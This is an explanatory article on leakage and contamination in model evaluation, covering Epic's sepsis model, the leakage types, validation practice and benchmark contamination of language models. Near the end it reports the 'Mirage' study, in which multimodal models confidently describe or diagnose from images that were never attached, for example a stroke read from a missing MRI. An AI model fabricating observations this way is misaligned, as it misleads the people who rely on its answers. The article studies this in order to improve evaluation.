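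Wong had also led the first large external validation, a test on data from a place not involved in building the model. That study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

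In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, applied the cut-off test to 77,582 hospital stays. When they included every score up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62. They then discarded every score calculated after the first sign that doctors were treating or investigating sepsis, such as antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen). The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Version 1's modest ability to rank patients had therefore depended on what their doctors were already doing.

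### Version 2, before and after doctors act

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model locally. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of encounters. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Version 2's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the site. This is good evidence that version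 2 does not depend on treatment the way version 1 did.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing doctors the scores. Using Sepsis-3, the same definition of sepsis as Wong and colleagues, they found an AUC of 0.89. The AUC did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the group of patients being compared had also changed, so lost information may not explain the whole drop.

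These scores summarise each patient's stay in a single number, but a nurse receives a new score every 15 minutes and has to decide whether to act on it. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of testing on 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston. The patient-level AUC was 0.86 and the prediction-level AUC was 0.62.

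The patient-level method takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score from the entire stay for those who don't. Suppose a patient's score passes the alert threshold on Monday, drops, and passes it again on Thursday, five hours before sepsis begins. The method counts Thursday's alert as a success and leaves out Monday's, though the nurse could not have known on Monday that the alert was three days early. Choosing which score to count therefore uses knowledge of the outcome, even if every input to the model is legitimate. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they had less time to trigger false alarms.

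For the prediction-level test, Tuttle and colleagues went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This test produced 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 in the patient-level test. Hospitals often silence repeated alerts. With a simulated eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct.

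| Study | Version | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan validation, 2021 | 1 | Up to sepsis | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Up to sepsis | 0.62 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Before signs of treatment | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | Up to sepsis | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Up to sepsis | 0.82–0.92 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Before doctors' first orders | 0.80–0.90 |
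| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | One result per encounter | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Before first lactate order | 0.75 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Highest score per patient | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Hour by hour | 0.62 |

Tuttle and colleagues' AUC of 0.62 is much lower than other prediction-level results. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for the next eight. One reason may be that the Boston hospitals used Epic's general model without local tuning. The method of averaging may also matter. When all hours are pooled, a model can get a higher AUC by giving high scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUC for each hour and averaged them, which removes that advantage.

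Version 2 clearly ranks patients better than version 1, including before doctors act, but the case for relying on its alerts is much weaker. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged in Wong and colleagues' study went on to develop sepsis. With a 12-hour prediction window, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model could not produce a reliable score for them before their sepsis began.

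### When the label contains the inputs

In sepsis prediction, the label comes from the same records as the inputs, a problem that dating the inputs does not solve. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors order a culture and antibiotics and a score of organ function worsens by at least two points. Software calculates that score from laboratory results and vital signs, which are also inputs to the model. Moor and colleagues call this circularity. In the worst case, a model would only reproduce the rule that defines sepsis and would not detect sepsis any earlier than the rule does.

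The data behind the label is hard to separate in time from the data behind the prediction. The organ score can change at any point from 48 hours before the suspected infection to 24 hours after it, and it uses the worst measurements of the preceding 24 hours. A label can therefore depend on measurements that are 96 hours old. Moor and colleagues suspect that strict separation would exclude too many patients, since sepsis often begins soon after admission. Schamoni and colleagues instead asked intensive care doctors to label patients through a questionnaire, but those doctors would have consulted the same measurements. As of 2021, nobody had tested how much circularity affects the results.

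The requirement for treatment also distorts the count of false alarms. If version 2 correctly flags a patient whose sepsis doctors never recognise or treat, the patient does not count as having sepsis under Sepsis-3, so the alert counts as false even though this patient most needed it. In Wong and colleagues' study, doctors could see the alerts, so an alert could prompt the culture and antibiotics that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues respond that the rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived, and that version 1 had already been producing alerts. In the other two studies, doctors could not see the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment.

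Dutta and colleagues list medication among version 2's inputs, so a hospital should ask Epic which drugs the model uses. A trial comparing deaths with and without the alerts would give better evidence, because a model that only repeated the definition of sepsis would be unlikely to save anyone. None of the three studies of version 2 made this comparison.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A model can pass every check on dates and labels and still be dangerous for the decision it informs. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another model, which produced readable rules, had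 learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Asthma was on the record at admission, and death is one of the clearest labels in medicine. The pattern would also have held in new data as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients this way.

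Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, while those with asthma die at a rate of 5% in intensive care and 20% at home. If the hospital has always sent asthma patients to intensive care, its records contain only the 5% rate. A model trained on those records correctly ranks asthma patients as low risk under existing care, but if the hospital used that ranking to send them home, 20% would die.

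Such a feature is legitimate for forecasting deaths under current practice, but misleading for deciding whom to admit, because the outcome depended on care given after admission, which patients who were turned away would not get. An auditor can look for such cases by asking what staff did between the prediction moment and the outcome, whether they did it more for some patients than others, and whether they would still do it once the model was in use. Deleting the asthma column before training would be a poor fix, because the model could recover much of the pattern from asthma drugs or other related features.

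The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they had found that problem only because a different model's rules were readable, and they could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but doctors could see that effect and remove it. The model predicted lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease too, probably because those patients had received faster care.

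## Keeping the test data separate, and what each mistake adds to the score

Checking the inputs one at a time can't reveal train-test contamination. Kapoor and Narayanan list it alongside illegitimate features and unrepresentative test sets, and distinguish eight types of leakage in all.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Developers score the model on its own training cases | A paper reports accuracy on its whole sample |
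| Joint preparation | A preparation step uses training and test data together | Developers copy rare cases to balance the data and then split it, so both sets contain copies of the same case |
| Joint feature selection | Test outcomes help decide which features to keep | Researchers pick the genes that best separate all their patients, then split the patients |
| Duplicates | Both sets contain the same record | A pooled collection includes one X-ray twice |
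| Illegitimate features | An input gives away the target | Blood pressure drugs "predict" high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | Some test cases are older than the training cases | A model trained on 2024 data predicts 2023 |
| Dependent samples | Training and test cases are related | Both sets contain tissue images from one patient |
| Biased test sample | The test cases differ from those the claim is about | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

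Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) argue in *Don't Push the Button!* that a biased test sample is not leakage, because it distorts the evaluation without passing any information to the model. They say the same about scoring many models on one test set and reporting the best. Their argument is weaker in the second case, because a developer who chooses the model with the best test score has used the test data to build the system. Both problems are likely to make the reported score too high, whether or not they count as leakage.

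### Counting the affected papers

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by its last update in May 2024. In 14 of the 41 reviews, researchers found papers with no separate test set.

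The true number is certainly higher, because most reviewers did not check the code and a search misses reviews that use another name for the same error.

The list of reviews can't show what share of papers have leakage. Twenty-one of the reviews don't give the number of papers examined. In the other 20, the share affected ranges from 15% (18 of 122 neuroimaging papers) to 100% (all 17 papers on satellite images). One review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers, accounts for almost a quarter of the affected papers on the list. Reviews are also included only if they found errors, so fields without errors would not appear.

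### Splitting by what will be new

To avoid these errors, developers should split the data before doing anything else with it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise first deciding what will be new when the model is used, such as a patient, a scanner or a hospital. All the records from one patient, scanner or hospital then go on the same side of the split.

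Suppose researchers want to detect an illness from recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). They record 30 people and cut the recordings into 20 short segments per person. If they split the 600 segments at random, almost everyone will have segments in both the training and test sets. The model can then learn to identify each person from their anatomy and recording conditions, and recall whether that person was ill. Its test score would be a fair estimate of how well it does on new segments from these 30 people, but not of how well it does on other people. A random split could therefore be right for a device that monitors people it already has data on, but not for a tool that diagnoses new patients.

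The 600 segments also contain much less evidence than 600 people would. A common approximation for the effective sample size is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per person and ρ is the correlation between rows from the same person. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.6, this gives 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 48. Repeating the random split many times would make the score look stable, but each repetition would have the same fault.

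If the model will predict the future, the test data should all be later than the training data. If it will be used in new hospitals, developers should hold out whole hospitals for testing, though a study with three hospitals then gets only three results, one for each hospital held out. Developers should also look for duplicates before splitting the data, and keep altered copies of an image, such as rotated ones, on the same side of the split as the original.

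### Preparing the data and choosing the model

Once the data is split, any step that learns from data should use only the training set. Replacing missing values with a column's average is one such step, because the average depends on which rows go into it. The same rule applies to rescaling, selecting features, copying rare cases and choosing the score that triggers an alert. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius is safe at any point because the formula is fixed.

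Using test data to select features can greatly inflate a model's accuracy. Suppose a data set has 60 patients, 10,000 features of random noise and randomly assigned diagnoses. About 100 features will pass a significance test at the 1% level by chance. If a researcher selects the best features using all 60 patients, the selection depends partly on the held-out patients' diagnoses, so the features will appear to predict those diagnoses too. In a teaching example that Baygin and colleagues constructed, this mistake gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Selecting the features using only the training patients reduces it to 51.7%, close to guessing.

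Developers with small data sets often can't set aside a large test set, so they use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until each fold has been the test set. They have to repeat every preparation step in each round.

If developers also use these scores to choose between models, the winner's score will be too high, because it probably won partly by luck. Nested validation avoids this by choosing the model inside each round. With ten possible settings for a model and five folds at each level, it works as follows:

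1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into five inner folds, and use ordinary cross-validation on them to score all ten settings. This takes 50 models.
3. Retrain the best setting on all the data outside the outer fold, and score it once on the outer fold.
4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation with five outer rounds trains 5 × (50 + 1) = 255 models if each round uses 50 to choose a setting and one more to test that choice. The average score across rounds estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of setting, and different rounds may choose different settings. If the data has groups, such as several records per patient, both the inner and outer splits should keep each group together. Nested cross-validation doesn't help if someone has already selected features using all the data. It is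 unnecessary when the model was fixed in advance and there is a large, untouched test set.

Developers should use a test set once, after every decision is final. If the result leads them to change anything, that test set has become development data and they need a new one.

An auditor can check for much of this by shuffling the outcomes among the cases and rerunning the whole analysis, from data preparation to the final score. Without leakage, the score should fall to about chance, because there is nothing left to learn. bioLeak's shuffling test keeps the finished model instead of retraining it, so it reacts to any successful prediction, whether or not leakage caused it. Rerunning everything avoids that problem but doesn't detect leaked columns, since shuffling breaks their link with the outcome too. It also doesn't detect duplicates unless both copies receive the same shuffled outcome.

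### Two measurements of the damage

Two preprints measured how much individual mistakes add to a score. Both authors ran each analysis twice on the same data, once correctly and once with a deliberate mistake. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) tested five mistakes on eight data sets, with three kinds of model and five random splits, for 600 paired comparisons. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), by the designer of the workflow grammar, used 2,047 data sets, with a median of about 1,900 rows and 18 features.

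The table gives the average effects in AUC points, where one point is 0.01.

| Mistake | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling with all the data | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 | – |
| Target encoding with all the data | +2.42 | +2.1 |
| Selecting features with all the data | +1.93 | +0.1 usually, +1.8 with many features per row |
| Copying test rows into the training data | +1.52 | +1.3 to +2.6 in flexible models |
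| Stopping training according to the test score | – | +0.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score | – | +4.0 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | – | +1.6 or +4.5 |

Both found that rescaling with all the data makes almost no difference. Adding the test rows barely changes a column's average in a data set of ordinary size, and the calculation doesn't use the outcomes. Sharma's result for filling gaps is similar, but it applies to column medians with 20% of values missing at random. It doesn't show that the imputation in the civil war study was harmless, because that imputation used the outcomes.

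Sharma and Roth both found that copied test rows inflate the score more for models flexible enough to fit individual rows. When Sharma copied 20% of the test rows into the training data, the AUC rose by 2.55 points for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression. Roth compared six kinds of model and found the largest effects in decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly.

Using the test data to select features seems to inflate the score more when a data set has many features relative to its rows. Roth found that this mistake added an average of only 0.1 points on 72 ordinary data sets, but 1.8 points on 49 data sets with more than one feature for every ten rows. Sharma found an average of 1.93 points after adding between 150 and 300 columns of random noise to each of eight data sets, which put seven of them above that ratio. The number of features therefore probably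 explains why Sharma's figure is so much higher than Roth's 0.1, though the two also used different selection methods. The mistake matters little for a researcher with 20 features and 2,000 patients, but it could make the result meaningless for one with 10,000 genes and 60 patients.

The effects behind these averages vary a lot between data sets. Target encoding added 9.79 points on one of Sharma's data sets, a survey about extramarital affairs, and almost nothing on a wine data set where the AUC was already near 1.0. With only eight data sets, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.62 to 4.89 points.

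Both studies mainly cover simple tabular data with yes-or-no outcomes, and neither tested neural networks. Their figures are not upper limits, since correcting one paper's joint imputation in the civil war study lowered that paper's best AUC by 30 points.

Most of these experiments also used random splits, which can hide leakage between related rows. Roth separately compared random splits with splits by date, using training sets of equal size. On 14 data sets with real dates, random splitting raised the AUC by an average of 2.3 points, but only about 57% of the data sets showed any increase. In one data set on credit card fraud, the increase was 12 points in a sample of 20,000 rows but 1.3 in the full data. Because most public data sets have had their identifiers removed, he tested splitting by group on only one data set, where it made a difference of about one point. The evidence is therefore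 thinnest for patient records, where splitting by group probably matters most.

An auditor can't count on noticing a few extra points, because the usual error margins are too narrow. Roth found that the usual 95% interval from five-fold cross-validation contained the score on a large held-out set only 55% of the time. The formula divides the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds, which assumes that the folds are independent, but they share most of their training data. Without that division, the interval contained the held-out score about 87% of the time.

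### How target encoding leaks

Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of the rows in it. A bank might replace each postcode with the share of past loans there that ended in default. If an analyst calculates these shares before splitting the data, each test row's own outcome becomes part of its feature.

A default counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0. A postcode's encoded value is the average outcome of its loans, so in a postcode with *c* loans, each loan's own outcome changes the value by 1/*c*. For example, if a postcode has two loans and one was repaid, the encoded value is 0.5 if the other defaulted and 0 if it was also repaid.

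Sharma tested this with a randomly assigned category, which should have been useless for prediction. The third column below shows the AUC that such a feature would have on its own if half the loans defaulted. With *c* = 2, a defaulter's value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and a non-defaulter's is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. The defaulter ranks higher in three of the four pairs and ties in the other. Counting a tie as half, the AUC is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. The last column shows how much the leak raised the AUC in Sharma's test of a logistic regression that also had other features.

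| Rows per category (*c*) | Weight of the row's own outcome (1/*c*) | AUC of the leaked feature alone | Measured inflation, AUC points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 5.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The measured effect is smaller than you might expect from the third column because the other features already accounted for most of the score, and because Sharma smoothed the averages, which pulls the averages for small categories towards the overall average.

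As category size *c* rises from 2 to 50, the weight of a row's own outcome falls 25-fold, but the inflation falls only about tenfold. One reason is that averages over larger categories vary less by chance, so a small shift is easier to detect. Large categories therefore reduce the leak without removing it. The analyst can remove it by calculating the values for test rows from training outcomes alone and leaving each training row's own outcome out of that row's value.

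### Choosing by test score

The largest effects in Roth's column of the table came from using test scores to make choices, though duplicated rows added more than 7 points in his most extreme tests. From 19 configurations of three kinds of model, he picked ten at random and kept the one with the best test score. On average, its AUC was 4.0 points higher than that of a randomly chosen configuration.

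Some of that gap is real, since the best of ten configurations is often a better model than a random one. The comparison also has a flaw. With only one configuration on each side, there is nothing to choose between, so the difference should average zero, but it averaged −2.1 points. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise should have almost cancelled out over 2,047 data sets. A more likely reason is that he compared a score from a single test set with a cross-validated one. The 4.0 points are therefore only a rough measure of inflation.

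His figures for random seeds need even more care. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so changing it produces a slightly different random forest. In one experiment, reporting the best of ten seeds instead of their average added 4.5 points. In another experiment on 1,965 data sets, the best of ten added 1.6 points for random forests and the best of 100 added 2.6. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it gives the same result with every seed.

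Roth gives both 4.5 and 1.6 as the effect at his typical data set size and doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is easier to interpret because he states which model it applies to. It also fits better with his finding that a random forest's AUC typically has a standard deviation of 0.27 points between seeds. If the scores vary roughly normally, the best of ten seeds would beat the average by about 0.4 points in a typical data set, though a minority of very noisy data sets could raise the mean effect.

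The choice of figure affects one of Roth's main conclusions. He treats the gain from seeds as pure luck and uses it to estimate that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain from choosing configurations at typical sizes. With the 1.6 figure, the same reasoning would put luck's share at well under half.

Roth also concludes that the gain from seeds almost disappears by 5,000 rows. It falls from 5.9 points at 2,000 rows to 0.7 at 5,000. If it shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, as he says it should, it would still be about 3.7 points. But the 5.9 and 0.7 figures come from different groups of data sets, which may explain much of the drop. Roth has not yet published the raw results that would settle these questions. A developer can avoid the problem by making choices with validation data rather than test data.

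### Test questions in a language model's training text

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet, where many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are also published. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the training text, a model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. The benchmark's designers can't prevent this form of train-test contamination by splitting their own data.

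*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) directly measured the effect of seeing test answers during training. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with a gap and four possible values to fill it. Nothing in the task indicates which value is correct, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess and gets about 25% right. Singh trained two copies of each model, showing each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, to compare results on the same task with and without exposure.

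Exposure to the test tasks raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model (Mistral 7B or Gemma 4 31B) and the programming language. Rewording the tasks barely changed this gain. When the names and structure of the data or functions were changed, the gain was still 2.8 to 5.6 points. Rewording old questions is therefore not a reliable way to clean a contaminated benchmark.

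The experiment doesn't show how much contamination has raised any public score, because Singh presented each answer 64 times in a short extra round of training, whereas a real test question may appear only a few times among trillions of words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a 2025 study by Kocyigit and colleagues in which contamination severely inflated translation scores and larger models were more sensitive to it.

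SWE-bench Verified is an example of how hard contamination is to measure. It contains 500 real programming problems from 12 public code projects, and a model solves a problem if its change to the code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released it in 2024 after experts screened problems from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

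The audit found two faults. First, reviewers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. This figure is not a contamination rate. In many cases the tests rejected correct solutions because they required something the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI does not report how many problems were contaminated or how much this raised any model's score.

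The two faults can reinforce each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A capable programmer without that memory would probably have failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

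### How well detection works

Outsiders rarely have access to the training text, so researchers have tried to detect contamination from a model's behaviour. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models, mostly ones already known to be contaminated or clean. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%), compared with about half for random yes-or-no guesses.

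The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, tests whether a model predicts the suspect questions better than similar ones it was not trained on. It worked well when the two sets of questions closely matched. But it falsely flagged parts of two benchmarks as training data for the OLMo 2 models, probably because the comparison questions differed in style or difficulty. It also failed to detect a medical benchmark that all seven medical models had trained on.

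Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has another language model write the unseen questions, so they don't have to be supplied. When that model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, about the size of a benchmark, its text was easy to tell apart from real documents, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. With far more data, it was right in 23.

The third method, CoDeC, adds another example from the same benchmark to the prompt. This usually helps a model with unfamiliar material but can make it less confident about material it has memorised. CoDeC could tell broad types of source apart, but it gave nearly the same scores to parts of a benchmark that a model had trained on and parts it hadn't.

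Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that later training with reinforcement learning can hide the signs of earlier contamination. It also reports that training an advanced reasoning model on benchmark questions with worked solutions leaves little that existing methods can detect. A clean result from any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the questions. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable basis for that claim.

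Without those records, the best option is to use questions written after the model's training data ended, which works like a split by date. Some benchmarks add new questions regularly for this reason. The protection is temporary, because a benchmark that is clean today may be in tomorrow's training data (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). Keeping the questions private protects the test for longer, provided the developer being tested never receives them.

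New questions can also be faulty. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro because its checks found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro. OpenAI later audited Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

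## Testing the model with the necessary input withheld

Even a question that no model has seen before can contain cues to its answer. To check for this, an auditor can run a partial-input test, which removes the part of the input that the task should require and scores a model on the rest. If the task is to diagnose an illness from an X-ray, a model that receives only the written question should do no better than chance. This reverses Pfungst's experiment, in which Hans was still given the sum but could not see the cue.

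Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test case down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training cases.
4. Score it on the reduced test cases.

The auditor then compares the result with the score on the full input and with the best score possible without any input. Researchers call this last score the majority baseline, and it can be well above that of random guessing. If 85% of the answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. Training a model on only patient numbers and file names, as recommended earlier, is a partial-input test for tables.

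### Hypotheses without premises

The test became common in natural language inference. In this task a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Nobody should be able to work out the label from the hypothesis alone. The best-known data set, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Its creators showed paid workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

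Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and pairs of adjacent words in each hypothesis, without the premise. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test cases, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later data set with more varied premises, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

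The cues came from the workers' habits. An easy way to contradict a caption is to add "nobody", or to write that someone is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For entailment, workers often replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". They made neutral sentences longer by adding a reason or purpose. Each hypothesis is a correct example of its label, so someone checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

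Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten data sets and beat the majority baseline on six. On one of these six, where a program had generated the sentences from templates, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published model given both sentences scored 80.6%. On another data set, the hypothesis-only model scored 85.3%, but this was exactly the majority baseline, so the score revealed no shortcut.

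### Answer options without the question

The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the correct answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 33 percentage points. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

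To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers gave them the questions with four identical or blank options, so that only memory could identify the correct letter. The models scored barely above the baseline, so they probably had not memorised the letters. They may still have memorised the wording of the correct answers, which this test cannot detect because all four options look the same.

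In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the answer options.

| Benchmark | Chance | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (image also withheld) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

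MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which are probably easier to tell from the right answer than wrong options written by people. Before training, the same small model scored only 23% from MMLU-Pro's options alone. Prompting an existing model without training it can therefore miss most of the clues in the options.

Models sometimes need real knowledge to answer correctly without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models and read samples of their written reasoning. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers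 replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

In other cases the models guessed the question and answered that. On ARC, a benchmark of school science, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. A model's written reasoning is not fully reliable evidence of how it chose its answer, but these results suggest that an auditor who finds a high options-only score should look at individual questions before discarding the benchmark.

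### Medical images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the test on four leading 2025 models that accept images (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5). They used three medical or biological benchmarks (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three general ones (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The prompts still referred to an image or video, but none was attached.

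On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was generally highest on the medical ones.

The models seldom mentioned that anything was missing. In a separate test, the researchers asked 200 questions about images that did not exist. All the models they tried described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time, on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and diagnosed a stroke from an MRI scan. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a "mirage". They also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times in each of five medical fields, and diseases came up more often in total than "normal" or no diagnosis. If a patient's scan fails to upload, a model could confidently diagnose an illness the patient doesn't have.

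The researchers trained a language model that cannot process images, using 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. On ReXVQA's private test questions, it scored higher than every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions.

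The result does not show that the small model would be useful in a hospital, because its training and test questions came from the same benchmark. It could learn how the questions are worded, how the wrong options differ from the right ones and how common each finding is. The radiologists presumably had not studied 100,000 of the questions first, and the paper doesn't explain how they were scored. The result is therefore strong evidence against using ReXVQA to measure how well a model reads X-rays, but weak evidence about how well doctors read them.

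### Correcting for chance

Asadi and colleagues summarise each test by dividing the accuracy without the image by the accuracy with it. If a model gets 60% without the image and 80% with it, the ratio is 60/80 = 0.75.

With four options, however, random guessing would get 25%. Subtracting this from both scores gives a ratio of (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35/55, or 0.64. The correction matters most when the score without the image is close to chance. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 50% without the image and 80% with it has an uncorrected ratio of 0.63 but a corrected ratio of zero, because guessing alone would get 50%. VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions, so its uncorrected ratio would be high even if the wording of the questions gave no clue to the answers.

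The study does not correct its ratios, but it reports enough figures for readers to correct them for three models on two benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question and MMMU-Pro has four.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
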